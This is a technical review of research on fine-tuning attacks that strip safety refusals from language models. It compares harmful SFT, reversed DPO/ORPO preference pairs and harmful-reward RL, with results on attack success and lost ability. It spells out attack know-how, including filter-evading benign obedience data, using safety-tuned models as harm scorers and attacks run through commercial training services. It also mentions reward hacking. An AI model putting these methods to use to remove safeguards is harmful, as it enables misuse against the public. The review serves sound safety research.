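Including refusals of dangerous requests in the training data makes the most harmful answers much less common. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful demonstrations plus a varying number of refusals. Without refusals, 91.8% of test answers got the top harm rating. This fell to 72.1% with 10 refusals, 26.4% with 50 and 23.0% with 100. If SFT reproduced the proportions in its data, as it does in the two-answer example once training has fully converged, the last three figures would be about 91%, 67% and 50%. The measured figures also fall as refusals are added, but they are lower than these. One plausible reason is that the model started out refusing and training stopped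 before convergence. Another is that the figures count only answers with the top rating, which leaves out half-hearted harmful answers.

The original 2023 attack no longer works as simply on commercial services, because OpenAI, Google and others now filter the data that customers upload. Much of the newer attack research that Huang and colleagues review is about data that gets past such filters. Later work has also found problems from fine-tuning on insecure computer code and on records of models carrying out tasks as agents.

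The most important revision is that an attacker may gain little by removing a model's refusals, because the model can still provide only the information it has. Huang and colleagues summarise a July 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues, who fine-tuned a leading open-weight model on harmful material and found only a slight increase in its biological and cybersecurity risk.

### Whether the model loses general ability

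An attack is less useful to the attacker if it makes the model much less capable, so Yang, Lermen, Zhan and their colleagues also ran standard benchmarks before and after fine-tuning in their separate studies. Yang and colleagues tested eight models, whose average scores across six benchmarks changed by between -1.0 and +2.6 points. Lermen and colleagues saw a one-point gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, GPT-4 fell from 82.0% to 81.3% on MMLU and lost three points on a test of commonsense reasoning.

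Some individual scores changed more than the averages did. Falcon-7B, one of the models that Yang and colleagues attacked, lost 6.4 points on a set of hard reasoning tasks but offset the loss with gains on other tasks. They also found that models trained on more harmful examples became less helpful on a test of truthful answering. These results suggest that a small harmful dataset usually reduces general ability only slightly, and that a larger one can reduce it more.

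None of these benchmarks measures how good the harmful answers are. Yang and colleagues came closest by asking two annotators to rate the answers of an attacked Llama 2 model, and the annotators put 76% of them in the most harmful category. But an answer can look harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work. This also matters for feedback, where a model can learn to write answers that score well but wouldn't work.

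### Forgetting refusals and recovering harmful answers

When a model stops refusing, it could be losing its tendency to refuse, or regaining a tendency, learned from its original training text, to give harmful answers. Huang and colleagues call the first forgetting and the second "revitalization", and they measure each with a loss.

The researchers started with a Llama 2 model that had no safety training and taught it to refuse, so they knew exactly which refusals it had learned. They then fine-tuned it on sentiment data mixed with harmful demonstrations. The loss on the original refusals rose with the share of harmful data, which is the forgetting of safety training. In a second experiment, they trained on harmful demonstrations alone and tracked the loss on harmful answers at each step. The loss fell on the answers in the training set and also on harmful answers the model had never seen,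 and this second drop is the recovery of harmful behavior.

There is fairly good evidence that fine-tuning on harmful demonstrations recovers abilities the model already had rather than teaching it new ones. A hundred English examples can't teach a model to explain crimes in Chinese, so the attacked Llama 2 must have had that ability already. The GPT-4 experiment also supports this. Zhan and colleagues took their demonstrations from a much weaker model, an uncensored version of Llama 2, yet the fine-tuned GPT-4 scored about as well as the original on general tests. It seems to have learned to comply without becoming as weak as the model that wrote its examples.

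Forgetting can't fully explain the rise in harmful outputs either. Huang and colleagues used the same mixtures to fine-tune a Llama 2 model that had never learned to refuse, so it had no refusals to forget. Its harmful score also rose with the share of harmful examples. The safety-tuned version was slightly more resistant until that share got high enough.

These experiments don't show whether the loss on refusals or the loss on harmful answers changes faster. Huang and colleagues plot the refusal loss at the end of training against the harmful share of the data, but they plot the harmful-answer loss against the number of training steps, so the two curves can't be compared directly.

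The two-answer example does give a prediction, because the SFT loss on each answer follows from the probability of complying.

| Probability of complying | Loss on the compliant answer | Loss on the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Recovery of harmful answers outpaces forgetting of refusals until the model complies half the time, and most of the forgetting happens after that. The loss on refusals barely changes as compliance rises from 1% to 10%. However, when there are only two possible answers, both losses depend only on the probability of complying, so they measure the same change. A real model can become less likely to use the exact wording of its refusals and still refuse, or become more likely to give harmful answers while a refusal remains its most likely reply.

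Yi and colleagues provide some evidence that the two processes are partly separate. They measured the cosine similarity between the update from the customer's data and the update that would improve the model's refusals, as the share of harmful data varied. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. When all the data was harmful, it was −0.16. Harmful demonstrations therefore work slightly against refusal, but most of each update goes in directions that hardly affect the loss on refusals at that moment, and the damage builds up over many steps.

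### Why harmless data can also weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned their two models on Alpaca, a widely used, benign collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. The share of test requests that got a maximally harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Dolly, another everyday collection, did slightly less damage. In both models, safety declined most on requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on harmless datasets also raised GPT-4's average harm rating, from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5.

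Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations for the loss of refusals. The first is ordinary forgetting. The weights that produce refusals also have other functions, and when training changes them for a new task without including any examples of refusals, the model becomes less likely to refuse. The second is a tension between being helpful and being harmless. Every example in Alpaca shows a request followed by an answer that complies, and a model that generalizes too broadly from these examples will also comply with dangerous requests.

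Some later evidence favours the second explanation. Huang and colleagues found that training on sentiment data alone barely changed the harmful score. Yi and colleagues found that the update from clean sentiment data did not conflict with the update towards refusal (their cosine similarity was 0.02). Labelling a sentence as positive or negative isn't much like obeying an instruction. If any training were enough to make a model forget, sentiment data should have changed the score more. Huang and colleagues also cite work showing that the most damaging harmless examples are those whose effect on the weights most resembles that of harmful examples.

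This comparison has a weakness, because Huang and colleagues deliberately chose gentle training settings under which the harmful score would not rise much. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca was more damaging with more aggressive settings. So the settings, as well as the data, may have contributed to the sentiment result.

Harmless data can do far more damage when it teaches obedience directly than when it is chosen at random. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations with no harmful content that trained the model to put following instructions above everything else. With a matching instruction at test time, 87.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and 72.1% of Llama 2's got the top harm rating, up from zero for both. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged the ten conversations. Huang and colleagues state that random harmless data is a weaker attack than harmful data.

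*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) reports that researchers found harmful samples in the training data of LLaVA, a model that handles images as well as text. Removing the samples and retraining the model only partly restored its safety.

Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data also restores safety only partly. When Qi and colleagues added 1,000 refusals to the Alpaca data, the share of harmful responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to 22.1%, still four times the share before fine-tuning. They weren't surprised, since the original model had learned to refuse through RLHF and the repair used only SFT. Their explanation is a guess, but if it is right, training on feedback builds something that imitation doesn't fully restore.

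### Findings that may or may not carry over to feedback

At the end of their 2023 paper, Lermen and colleagues suggested DPO as a direction for future research on attacks like theirs. Such research could test five findings from the work on demonstrations.

1. A few examples suffice. Ten to a hundred demonstrations can remove most refusals. For feedback it isn't obvious what to count, since a reversed pair contains two answers, and a harmful-reward run may use few requests but thousands of answers that the model writes itself.
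2. No harmful data is strictly needed. Everyday instructions with helpful answers weaken refusals. The counterpart would be honest labels or rewards for helpfulness, with no harmful answer anywhere in the data.
3. General ability may or may not suffer. Small sets of demonstrations mostly leave it alone. DPO also pushes probability away from refusals without controlling where it goes, and a reward model can favour bad answers, so feedback has ways of damaging a model that SFT lacks.
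4. The safety training was shallow. Qi and colleagues infer this from how quickly it came off. But SFT pushes hardest on the answers a model is least likely to give, so some of that speed may belong to the method of attack. If feedback takes much longer to remove the same refusals, the inference gets weaker.
5. Defences can slow the process. Mixing refusals into the customer's data kept flagged answers at 3.1% in the Gemma experiment when 5% of the data was harmful, but let them reach 37.5% at 25%. Such defences assume a fixed set of texts, and in harmful-reward RL there isn't one.

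## Training on reversed preference pairs

A reversed preference pair is a harmful demonstration plus a refusal marked as the worse reply. Researchers can therefore train one copy of a model on the harmful answers alone and another on the full pairs, which is the closest available comparison of imitation and feedback. Yi and colleagues tried both reversed SFT and reversed preference training in a 2023 study. Larger comparisons followed in 2025 and 2026, and their results depend heavily on which preference method the attacker uses.

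### The same harmful answers under SFT, DPO and ORPO

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on 390 dangerous requests from 13 categories, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained on the harmful answers with four SFT methods, and on the reversed pairs with two preference methods, DPO and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), a newer method that needs no reference model.

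All four SFT methods train a small set of added weights to imitate the harmful answers. They differ in details such as how many weights they add and whether they compress the original model. LoRA is the most useful for comparison with DPO and ORPO, which trained the same kind of added weights. In a further experiment, the team used SFT to train all of a model's weights. They then gave every model 1,900 dangerous requests and counted an answer as harmful if at least two of three automatic judges labeled it harmful. On a sample of 200 answers, the judges agreed with human labels 84% of the time.

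| Model | Before | SFT (LoRA) | SFT (all weights) | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 74% | 74% | 41% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 53% | 78% | 79% | 60% | 77% |
| GLM-4 9B | 25% | 75% | 80% | 43% | 69% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 9% | 51% | 23% | 80% |
| Average | 29% | 59% | 71% | 42% | 75% |

ORPO did the most damage on average, but its lead comes entirely from Gemma 2. On the other three models, ORPO averages 74%, LoRA 76% and SFT on all weights 78%. Those figures may be close to the highest possible on this test, since the judges probably wouldn't flag any model's answers to some of the 1,900 requests.

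Gemma 2 refused nearly everything at the start, and none of the four lightweight SFT methods got it above 11%. SFT on all its weights brought it to 51%, while ORPO brought it to 80% and changed less than 1% as many weights. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the way ORPO combines its two signals is the key factor. That is a strong claim to rest on one model, but results from a second dataset support it. On the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 study by Yang and colleagues, ORPO again came first, with an average of 61% against 48% for LoRA. It was also the only method that had much effect on Gemma 2, raising it from 2% to 54%.

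The paper describes DPO inconsistently. One passage places it in a second tier with LoRA, with average scores between 48% and 59%, while another calls it largely ineffective whatever the size of the dataset. DPO's measured average is 42%, which is below that range and only 13 points above the starting value. LoRA added 30 points, and the weakest SFT method added 7. "Largely ineffective" is therefore the better description, although it understates the effect on GLM-4 and Gemma 2, where DPO added 18 and 20 points. On Gemma 2, DPO outscored all four lightweight SFT methods.

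LoRA also needed the fewest examples. Thirteen demonstrations, one per category, were enough to raise the harmful share sharply on every model except Gemma 2, and the share levelled off at 65 demonstrations. With ORPO, the harmful share rose more gradually but ended higher, while DPO's effect stayed weak from 13 pairs to 390. The finding that a handful of examples can remove most refusals therefore applies only partly to ORPO and not to DPO. Pairs also don't save the attacker work, because each needs a refusal in addition to the harmful answer that a demonstration needs.

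Where both LoRA and ORPO succeeded, the resulting models gave harmful answers to much the same kinds of request, most often on malware, fraud, illegal activity and physical harm, and least often on legal and health questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the training data, because the pattern changed when they switched datasets but hardly changed with the model or the method. Automatic judges also tend to miss unsafe advice in regulated fields, which may have contributed to the low scores on law and health.

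### What the pairs did to general ability

Zhang and colleagues also tested each model on four standard benchmarks of factual knowledge, school mathematics, reading comprehension and common sense. The average score across models was 74.7 before the attacks, 68.5 after LoRA, 75.7 after DPO and 73.6 after ORPO.

Some of the drop in LoRA's scores comes from formatting. On the reading test, 22% of the attacked Llama 3.1's answers weren't in the required format and so counted as errors. The model had become worse at following instructions, which matters to users, but it hadn't necessarily lost the knowledge needed to answer.

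DPO's gain of one point is even less meaningful. Nearly all of it comes from the mathematics test, where Mistral rose from 50.0 to 62.5. Every mathematics score is a multiple of 1/64, so the team probably used only 64 questions. If so, Mistral answered eight more questions correctly.

On three of the models, ORPO damaged safety about as much as LoRA did, and it lowered general ability by only one point on average. Reversed pairs therefore don't have to make a model much less capable, even though a preference loss also lowers the probability of refusals.

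LoRA is hard to compare with the preference methods because the team trained the SFT methods, including LoRA, with a higher learning rate. This difference may explain some of LoRA's loss of ability and some of DPO's weakness. It does not explain the large gap between DPO and ORPO, which shared a learning rate.

### A second test of DPO

*HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies harmful-reward RL, but it also reports SFT and DPO runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for comparison. Both methods used the same harmful answers to the same 64 requests, and DPO used refusals as the rejected answers. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o-mini gave the answer the top harm rating of 5. Averaged over two test sets, the success rate was 1.8% before training, 84.3% after SFT and 42.4% after DPO.

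DPO again did much less damage than SFT with the same harmful text, but a rise of 41 points is still a serious loss of safety. It is also far more than the 6 points that DPO added to Llama 3.1 in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who used six times as many pairs. The two teams used different models, test requests and judges, so it is unclear why their results differ. Given this difference, the 6-point result alone is not enough reason to treat DPO as safe to offer.

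Liu and colleagues also report that the DPO model repeated the harmful request instead of answering it. They call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the trainer wanted. The term fits only loosely because DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. It would have to refer to the implicit reward, which can favour the harmful answer over the refusal in every training pair even when the model writes neither.

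The evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Rosati and colleagues as showing that DPO and PPO can do more damage than harmful SFT.

### Why ORPO does more damage than DPO

With w for the preferred answer and l for the rejected one, as before, the loss for a pair in ORPO is

ORPO loss = −log p(w) + λ × log(1 + odds(l)/odds(w)), where odds(y) = p(y)/(1 − p(y))

The first term is the SFT loss on the preferred answer. The second is large when the rejected answer is more likely than the preferred one, and λ sets its weight. ORPO is therefore a hybrid that trains the model to imitate the harmful answer and to favor it over the rejected one in the same step.

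In the two-answer example, the model complies 1% of the time, and a harmful demonstration pushes it towards compliance with a strength of 0.99. If λ is 0.1, ORPO's comparison term adds 0.2, for a total of 1.19, so more than four-fifths of ORPO's first push comes from imitation. A DPO step on the same pair has a strength of 0.05.

ORPO's comparison term also differs from DPO's in that it compares the odds of the two answers directly. DPO measures each answer against the reference model, so at the start of training it treats every pair as a tie, however firmly the model refuses. In ORPO, a firm refusal produces almost the largest push the term can give, and no part of the loss pulls the model back towards its safety-tuned starting point.

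On three of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested, imitation could account for nearly all of ORPO's effect, because LoRA did just as well without any comparisons. The Gemma 2 results are harder to explain by imitation alone, since LoRA reached 9% and DPO 23%, while ORPO, which combines imitation with comparisons, reached 80%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the comparison term weakens the refusal and the SFT term supplies a replacement.

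They looked for signs of this in how Gemma 2 processed one dangerous request, using the logit lens, which shows the words a model favours at each layer. The original model and the LoRA version both favoured apologies in their later layers. The DPO version favoured hesitant words such as "not" and "sure", and the ORPO version favoured the content of a harmful answer. This fits their explanation, but a single request is weak evidence.

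Running ORPO with λ set to zero would be a more direct test, because it turns ORPO into SFT and leaves everything else unchanged. If that run also undid Gemma 2's safety training, the training settings would be responsible. The existing comparison can't separate the effect of the settings from that of the preference objective, because the SFT and preference runs used different software and learning rates.

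### Likelihood displacement

DPO's weak results contradict the two-answer example, in which reversed pairs eventually lead to full compliance. A real model can also respond in other ways, such as changing the subject or repeating the question. Suppose training affects it as follows.

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal in the pair | 90% | 0.9% |
| The harmful answer in the pair | 1% | 0.5% |
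| Anything else | 9% | 98.6% |

The harmful answer is now half as likely as before, so the attack has failed to make it more likely. But the refusal has become a hundred times less likely, so the DPO loss with β = 0.1 improves from 0.69 to 0.52. The SFT loss on the harmful answer rises from 4.61 to 5.30. The ORPO loss with λ = 0.1 also rises, from 5.28 to 5.40, because the increase in its SFT term outweighs the decrease in its preference term.

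Razin and colleagues (2024) called this fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and studied it as a danger to honest developers. In one of their experiments, DPO training meant to strengthen a model's refusals made it refuse less often, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. With reversed pairs, the preferred answer is the harmful one, so displacement works against the attacker by making that answer less likely.

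The repeated requests that Liu and colleagues saw and the hesitant words inside Gemma 2 might both be signs of displacement, but neither proves it. Proving it would require measuring how likely the harmful training answers were before and after DPO.

Researchers also disagree about the cause of displacement. Razin and colleagues link it to pairs whose two answers the model represents similarly, such as two differently worded refusals, so that lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. A refusal and a set of harmful instructions have much less in common, so on this account reversed pairs should be affected less than most. Liu and colleagues instead attribute displacement to a large gap between the preferred and rejected answers.

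The two accounts may describe different failures. If the harmful answer and the refusal are similar, training makes both less likely. If they are very different, the model can lower the loss by making the refusal less likely, with little change in the probability of the harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues note that the refusals in attack data tend to follow a template, and a single repeated pattern should be especially easy to train away. They attribute DPO's weakness to its lack of word-by-word guidance towards a harmful answer.

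Another possible explanation is that the DPO runs were too short or their updates too small. DPO learns far more slowly than SFT in the two-answer example, and Zhang and colleagues also gave it a lower learning rate. But two observations suggest that undertraining is not the full explanation. Zhang and colleagues' DPO results stayed weak as the dataset grew from 13 pairs to 390, even though the number of updates grew with it. An undertrained model should also still refuse, whereas the one Liu and colleagues trained stopped refusing and started repeating the question.

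### Preference training on harmless data

Harmless demonstrations can weaken a model's refusals too, and Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, tested whether the choice of loss affects how much. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four harmless subjects (school mathematics, engineering, cybersecurity and law) and repeated parts of the experiment on four other models. They compared six methods and kept the model, the added weights and the optimiser settings the same:

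- SFT, DPO and ORPO;
- SFT with a KL penalty;
- conditional fine-tuning, which puts a control tag in front of each prompt;
- inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model links the behaviour to being asked for it.

They then measured how often five kinds of jailbreak succeeded, so their percentages are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, who asked the dangerous questions directly.

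The paper reports that models trained with the six methods were about equally vulnerable after a little training. With more training, vulnerability rose fastest under SFT and DPO, and models trained with ORPO ended up the safest. After the longest mathematics run, jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time against the ORPO model and 9.3% of the time against the model trained with inoculation prompting. But the ORPO model had learned less, solving 60.0% of the mathematics problems compared with 73.5% for the inoculation prompting model.

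ORPO was the most damaging method in one study and the safest in the other, and differences in the labels probably explain most of this. Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe answers among the rejected ones, so training on their pairs taught the model safety along with the subject. In both studies, ORPO moved the model a long way toward the behaviour its labels favoured, while DPO moved it much less with the same kind of labels. However, DPO did better than ORPO when Zhang and colleagues used both to repair damaged models, so ORPO doesn't always have the stronger effect.

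The unsafe rejected answers also complicate the comparison with SFT. SFT doesn't train on rejected answers, so it had no safety signal, and ORPO's advantage over it reflects the data as well as the loss. DPO does train on them, but the DPO loss in the paper omits the reference model. If the code matches the formula, this version of DPO lacked the term that usually keeps the trained model close to the starting model.

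The averages also don't clearly support the paper's claim that SFT and DPO were consistently more vulnerable across subjects. Averaged over all amounts of training on mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 8.5% of the time after SFT and 9.1% after DPO, both lower than the 10.1% for inoculation prompting and the 11.5% for SFT with a KL penalty. On each of the other three subjects, all six methods are within two percentage points of one another, with overlapping margins of error. ORPO's 6.8% on mathematics is the only average that clearly stands out. Averaging short and long runs can hide a gap that appears late in training, so SFT and DPO may still be more vulnerable in long runs, but that is a narrower claim than the paper's.

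DPO and ORPO also differed when Vennemeyer and colleagues gave the models a personality test for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. After the longest training runs, models trained with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting agreed more with statements expressing these traits, while those trained with ORPO or a KL penalty hardly changed. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that ORPO's SFT term anchors the model, though they offer their explanations only as hypotheses. The SFT term can't be enough on its own, because SFT by itself produced the largest shift.

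Harmless feedback can also weaken safety training, as harmless demonstrations did in the earlier experiments. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) found that preference tuning meant to reduce needless refusals can remove refusals of harmful requests as well.

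## Reinforcement learning with a reward for harmful answers

In each round of harmful-reward RL, the model writes several answers to a dangerous request, a scorer rates how harmful each one is, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. The attacker needs requests and a scorer but does not need example harmful answers.

An attacker can easily find a model to score harmful answers. Feng and colleagues used a small published classifier. Liu and colleagues used ratings from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as the reward, after giving it a usage policy and a five-level scale. Qwen3-8B is safety-tuned and gave a fully harmful answer to only 5.4% of their test requests. The attacker doesn't need an unsafe model as the scorer, because a model that refuses to write harmful instructions can still grade another model's attempts at them. When Liu and colleagues used a DeepSeek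 model as the scorer instead, the attack success rate on Llama 3 fell only from 96.9% to 93.7%.

The attack also needs few requests. Liu and colleagues used 64 in their main runs, and ten were enough to reach 89% on Llama 3. Huang and colleagues, in *Bait*, cite another team's result in which a single request was enough. But the model wrote about 25,600 answers during Liu and colleagues' main Llama 3 run. The finding that a few examples can undo safety training therefore applies to this kind of feedback only if we count requests, rather than answers, as examples.

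The loop also works through a commercial service. Huang and colleagues attacked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, through Tinker, the training service of Thinking Machines. The customer supplies the requests and the rewards, while Tinker runs the model and updates its weights. The average harm score that a judge model gave the answers rose from 0.3 to 79.2 on one standard set of dangerous requests and from 5.3 to 53.0 on another.

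### How quickly the reward takes effect

RL started slowly in the two-answer example because most groups of answers contained nothing to reward, but real runs start faster. On Llama 3, Liu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 1.8% before training, 79.7% after 20 updates and 96.9% after 100. Feng and colleagues overcame most of the safety training in their models in fewer than 100 steps.

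Graded scores probably explain much of the difference. The scorer in the two-answer example gave either 0 or 1. On the scale that Liu and colleagues used, a refusal earns 0, a vague but relevant answer earns 0.1, and an answer that engages with the request without proper caution earns 0.5. Even if no answer in a group is fully harmful, one can still score slightly higher than the others. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so three scores of 0 and one of 0.1 produce the same weights as three scores of 0 and one of 1. The model can therefore move from refusal to compliance in small steps, each reinforced as strongly as a large one.

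Firm refusals still slow RL down. Qwen3 reached 84.0% when it wrote four answers to each request and 94.1% when it wrote sixteen. The same change made almost no difference on Llama 3. Liu and colleagues conclude that strongly aligned models need more exploration, which fits the earlier prediction that stronger safety training hinders RL more than it hinders imitation.

### Two comparisons with SFT

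Feng and colleagues compared SFT and RL on three open-weight models: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B. Both methods used dangerous requests from the BeaverTails dataset, but RL used 4,000 requests and SFT used 15,000 with their answers. The runs took similar amounts of time on the same hardware. The team tried SFT at three learning rates, which control how far each update moves the weights.

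They then tested the models on two other sets of dangerous requests, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, and used a classifier to score the answers. They measured general ability with GSM8K (grade-school math), MATH (harder competition problems) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge of 14 subjects). These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, HarmBench | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
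|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 7.8% | 89.4% | 70.4% | 57.2% |
| SFT, lowest rate | 30.0% | 22.8% | 87.6% | 70.8% | 57.1% |
| SFT, middle rate | 65.5% | 38.3% | 33.2% | 61.0% | 49.6% |
| SFT, highest rate | 68.1% | 44.0% | 49.4% | 52.6% | 45.8% |
| RL | 78.6% | 45.0% | 89.2% | 72.4% | 57.1% |

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on five models, using the same 64 requests for both. An uncensored model with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of any model under attack, wrote the answers for SFT. Two of the five, DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen3, are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek-R1-Distill had no dedicated safety training, so it complied with harmful requests fairly often even before the attack. The attack success rates below are averages over two test sets, and the accuracies are averages over GSM8K and two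 text-classification tasks.

| Model | Attack success: before | After SFT | After RL | Accuracy: before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.8% | 84.3% | 96.9% | 78.3% | 66.1% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 87.2% | 97.8% | 81.0% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.5% | 79.7% | 94.8% | 87.9% | 87.7% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 29.1% | 84.5% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 82.8% | 82.7% |
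| Qwen3 8B | 5.4% | 89.7% | 94.1% | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.9% |

### How much more harmful the RL models are

RL produced more harmful answers than SFT on every model in both studies, but the gap was often modest. On HarmBench, the best SFT run on Qwen2.5-7B reached 44.0%, compared with 45.0% for RL. The gap was wider on Ministral-8B, with 43.8% for SFT and 56.5% for RL. The choice of RL algorithm also mattered. Feng and colleagues tried four on Qwen2.5-7B, and the StrongREJECT results ranged from 70.0% to 79.9%. The lowest was only two points above the best SFT run.

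Feng and colleagues used a second judge, Llama-3.1-70B, to rate from 0 to 10 how much each answer would help with the harmful request. Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers about equally often after the highest-rate SFT run and after RL, but its average rating on HarmBench was 7.0 after SFT and 9.0 after RL.

In the study by Liu and colleagues, the average attack success rate was 85.1% after SFT and 96.0% after RL. This comparison probably favours RL. GPT-4o-mini judged the final answers with the same five descriptions of harm that Qwen3 had used to set the reward, so the RL models had been trained on the criteria used to test them. Also, only the top rating, 5, counted as a success. Liu and colleagues note that the SFT models often kept disclaimers or partly avoided the question, which could lower an answer's rating to 4. The average ratings were much closer than the success rates, at 4.81 for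 SFT and 4.94 for RL, so some of the 11-point gap in success rates may reflect tone.

### How much ability each method costs

RL and SFT differ more in how much of the models' ability they preserve. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, RL changed each model's score by no more than about two points on any of the three ability tests. Each mathematics test had 500 questions, so changes that small could be due to chance. The two higher SFT rates lowered the Qwen models' scores far more, in the worst case from 89.4% to 33.2% on GSM8K.

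That fall is unlikely to reflect a loss of mathematical ability. The same model still solved 61.0% of the competition problems in MATH, which are much harder, so it can presumably still do grade-school arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on Llama 3, where SFT lowered the GSM8K score from 81.3% to 51.6% but the MATH score only from 29.4% to 28.4%. The small drop on the harder test doesn't support their description of this as significant degradation in reasoning.

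SFT may have changed how these models format answers, so that GSM8K scoring missed the answer or the model skipped the working. Formatting explained part of a similar loss in the experiments with reversed preference pairs. It can't explain all of the loss here, because Qwen2.5-7B also lost 18 points on MATH and 11 on MMLU-Pro at the highest rate, and Ministral-8B lost more on MATH than on GSM8K at the middle rate. For Qwen2.5-7B at the middle rate, the losses of 9 points on MATH and 8 on MMLU-Pro are probably better estimates of the damage than the 56 points on GSM8K.

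Feng and colleagues also measured whether the harmful answers were correct, which earlier work on demonstrations had mostly left out. They took an existing test of specialist knowledge with dangerous uses and rewrote the questions to make the malicious purpose explicit. Qwen2.5-7B answered 15.0% correctly before training, mostly because it refused. This rose to 52.1% after middle-rate SFT and 65.3% after RL. After the highest-rate SFT run it was only 11.8%, even though the same model gave harmful answers to 68.1% of the StrongREJECT requests. A model with a high attack success rate can therefore be willing to help with harmful tasks but bad at them.

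RL removed the refusals and left the model's existing knowledge usable. The reward came from a classifier that rates harmfulness and doesn't check facts, so the 65.3% isn't evidence that RL taught the model anything dangerous.

RL doesn't always preserve ability this well. In the study by Liu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 lost nearly six points of accuracy under RL, though it lost almost fourteen under SFT. When the team trained only LoRA weights, as Tinker does, average accuracy over the five models fell from 82.0% to 76.1% under RL and to 72.5% under SFT. The gap in attack success was much wider with LoRA, with rates of 95.1% for RL and 64.3% for SFT.

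### Whether the demonstrations explain the gap

Feng and colleagues conclude that SFT faces a strict trade-off between removing refusals and keeping ability, and that RL avoids it. But in Liu and colleagues' study, SFT left accuracy almost unchanged on two of the five models and raised it by more than eight points on another. Both teams trained Qwen2.5-7B with SFT at the same learning rate. Its GSM8K score fell by 56 points in Feng and colleagues' study, while its average accuracy on three tasks that included GSM8K fell by 0.2 points in Liu and colleagues'. A 56-point loss on GSM8K would have lowered that average by about 19 points unless scores on the other two tasks had risen.

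One possible reason is the quality of the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues used answers written by a model much larger than Qwen2.5-7B. Feng and colleagues used answers from BeaverTails, a 2023 dataset older than any of the models they attacked. If the BeaverTails answers are short or poorly reasoned, a model that imitates them will get worse at other tasks as well as at refusing. RL doesn't have this problem because the model learns from its own text.

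But the two SFT runs also differed in length. Feng and colleagues updated the weights about 1,900 times, and Liu and colleagues only about 80 times. Earlier results suggest that length matters at least as much as the quality of the demonstrations. The demonstrations in the GPT-4 attack of 2023 came from a much weaker model, yet GPT-4 kept nearly all of its general ability. Good demonstrations also don't guarantee that a model stays accurate, since Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 still lost between 12 and 14 points of accuracy after training on demonstrations from the larger model.

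Training for fewer passes through the demonstrations may have avoided some of that loss. In tuning runs on Llama 3, Liu and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 81% after 8 passes, close to the 84% their main run reached after 25. They don't report accuracy for the shorter run, so it's unclear whether it lost less.

Feng and colleagues gave RL and SFT roughly equal computing time, but RL made only about 100 updates while SFT made 1,900, because RL spends much of its time writing answers. RL also used the lowest of the three SFT learning rates. At that rate, SFT barely affected the ability of Qwen2.5-7B, but it raised harmful answers on StrongREJECT to only 30.0%, compared with 78.6% for RL. Each RL update therefore increased harmful answers much more on average. A likely reason is that SFT has to teach the model both to comply and to copy the wording of somebody else's answers, while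 RL compares answers that the model wrote itself and mostly reinforces the differences that affect harm.

The trade-off also isn't strict on every model. On Ministral-8B, the lowest SFT rate raised the StrongREJECT figure from 20.1% to 69.0%, while GSM8K stayed about the same and the other two ability scores fell by three or four points. The team tested no rates between the lowest and the middle one, which was ten times higher. An intermediate rate might have given a similar result on the Qwen models.

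RL also faces this trade-off. Liu and colleagues repeated their Llama 3 attack with higher RL learning rates. At five times the usual rate, attack success stayed at 97%, but accuracy ended at 54.9%, well below the 66.1% after SFT. At ten times the usual rate, the same rate they used for SFT, attack success and accuracy had both fallen to zero by the end of the run.

Both studies therefore show that RL can remove refusals with little loss of ability, and that SFT often causes a larger loss. They don't show how much of this difference comes from the method, because the quality of the demonstrations, the number of updates and the learning rate also differed between the RL and SFT runs. Any of these could account for a substantial part of the gap.

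### Why training on the model's own answers may preserve ability

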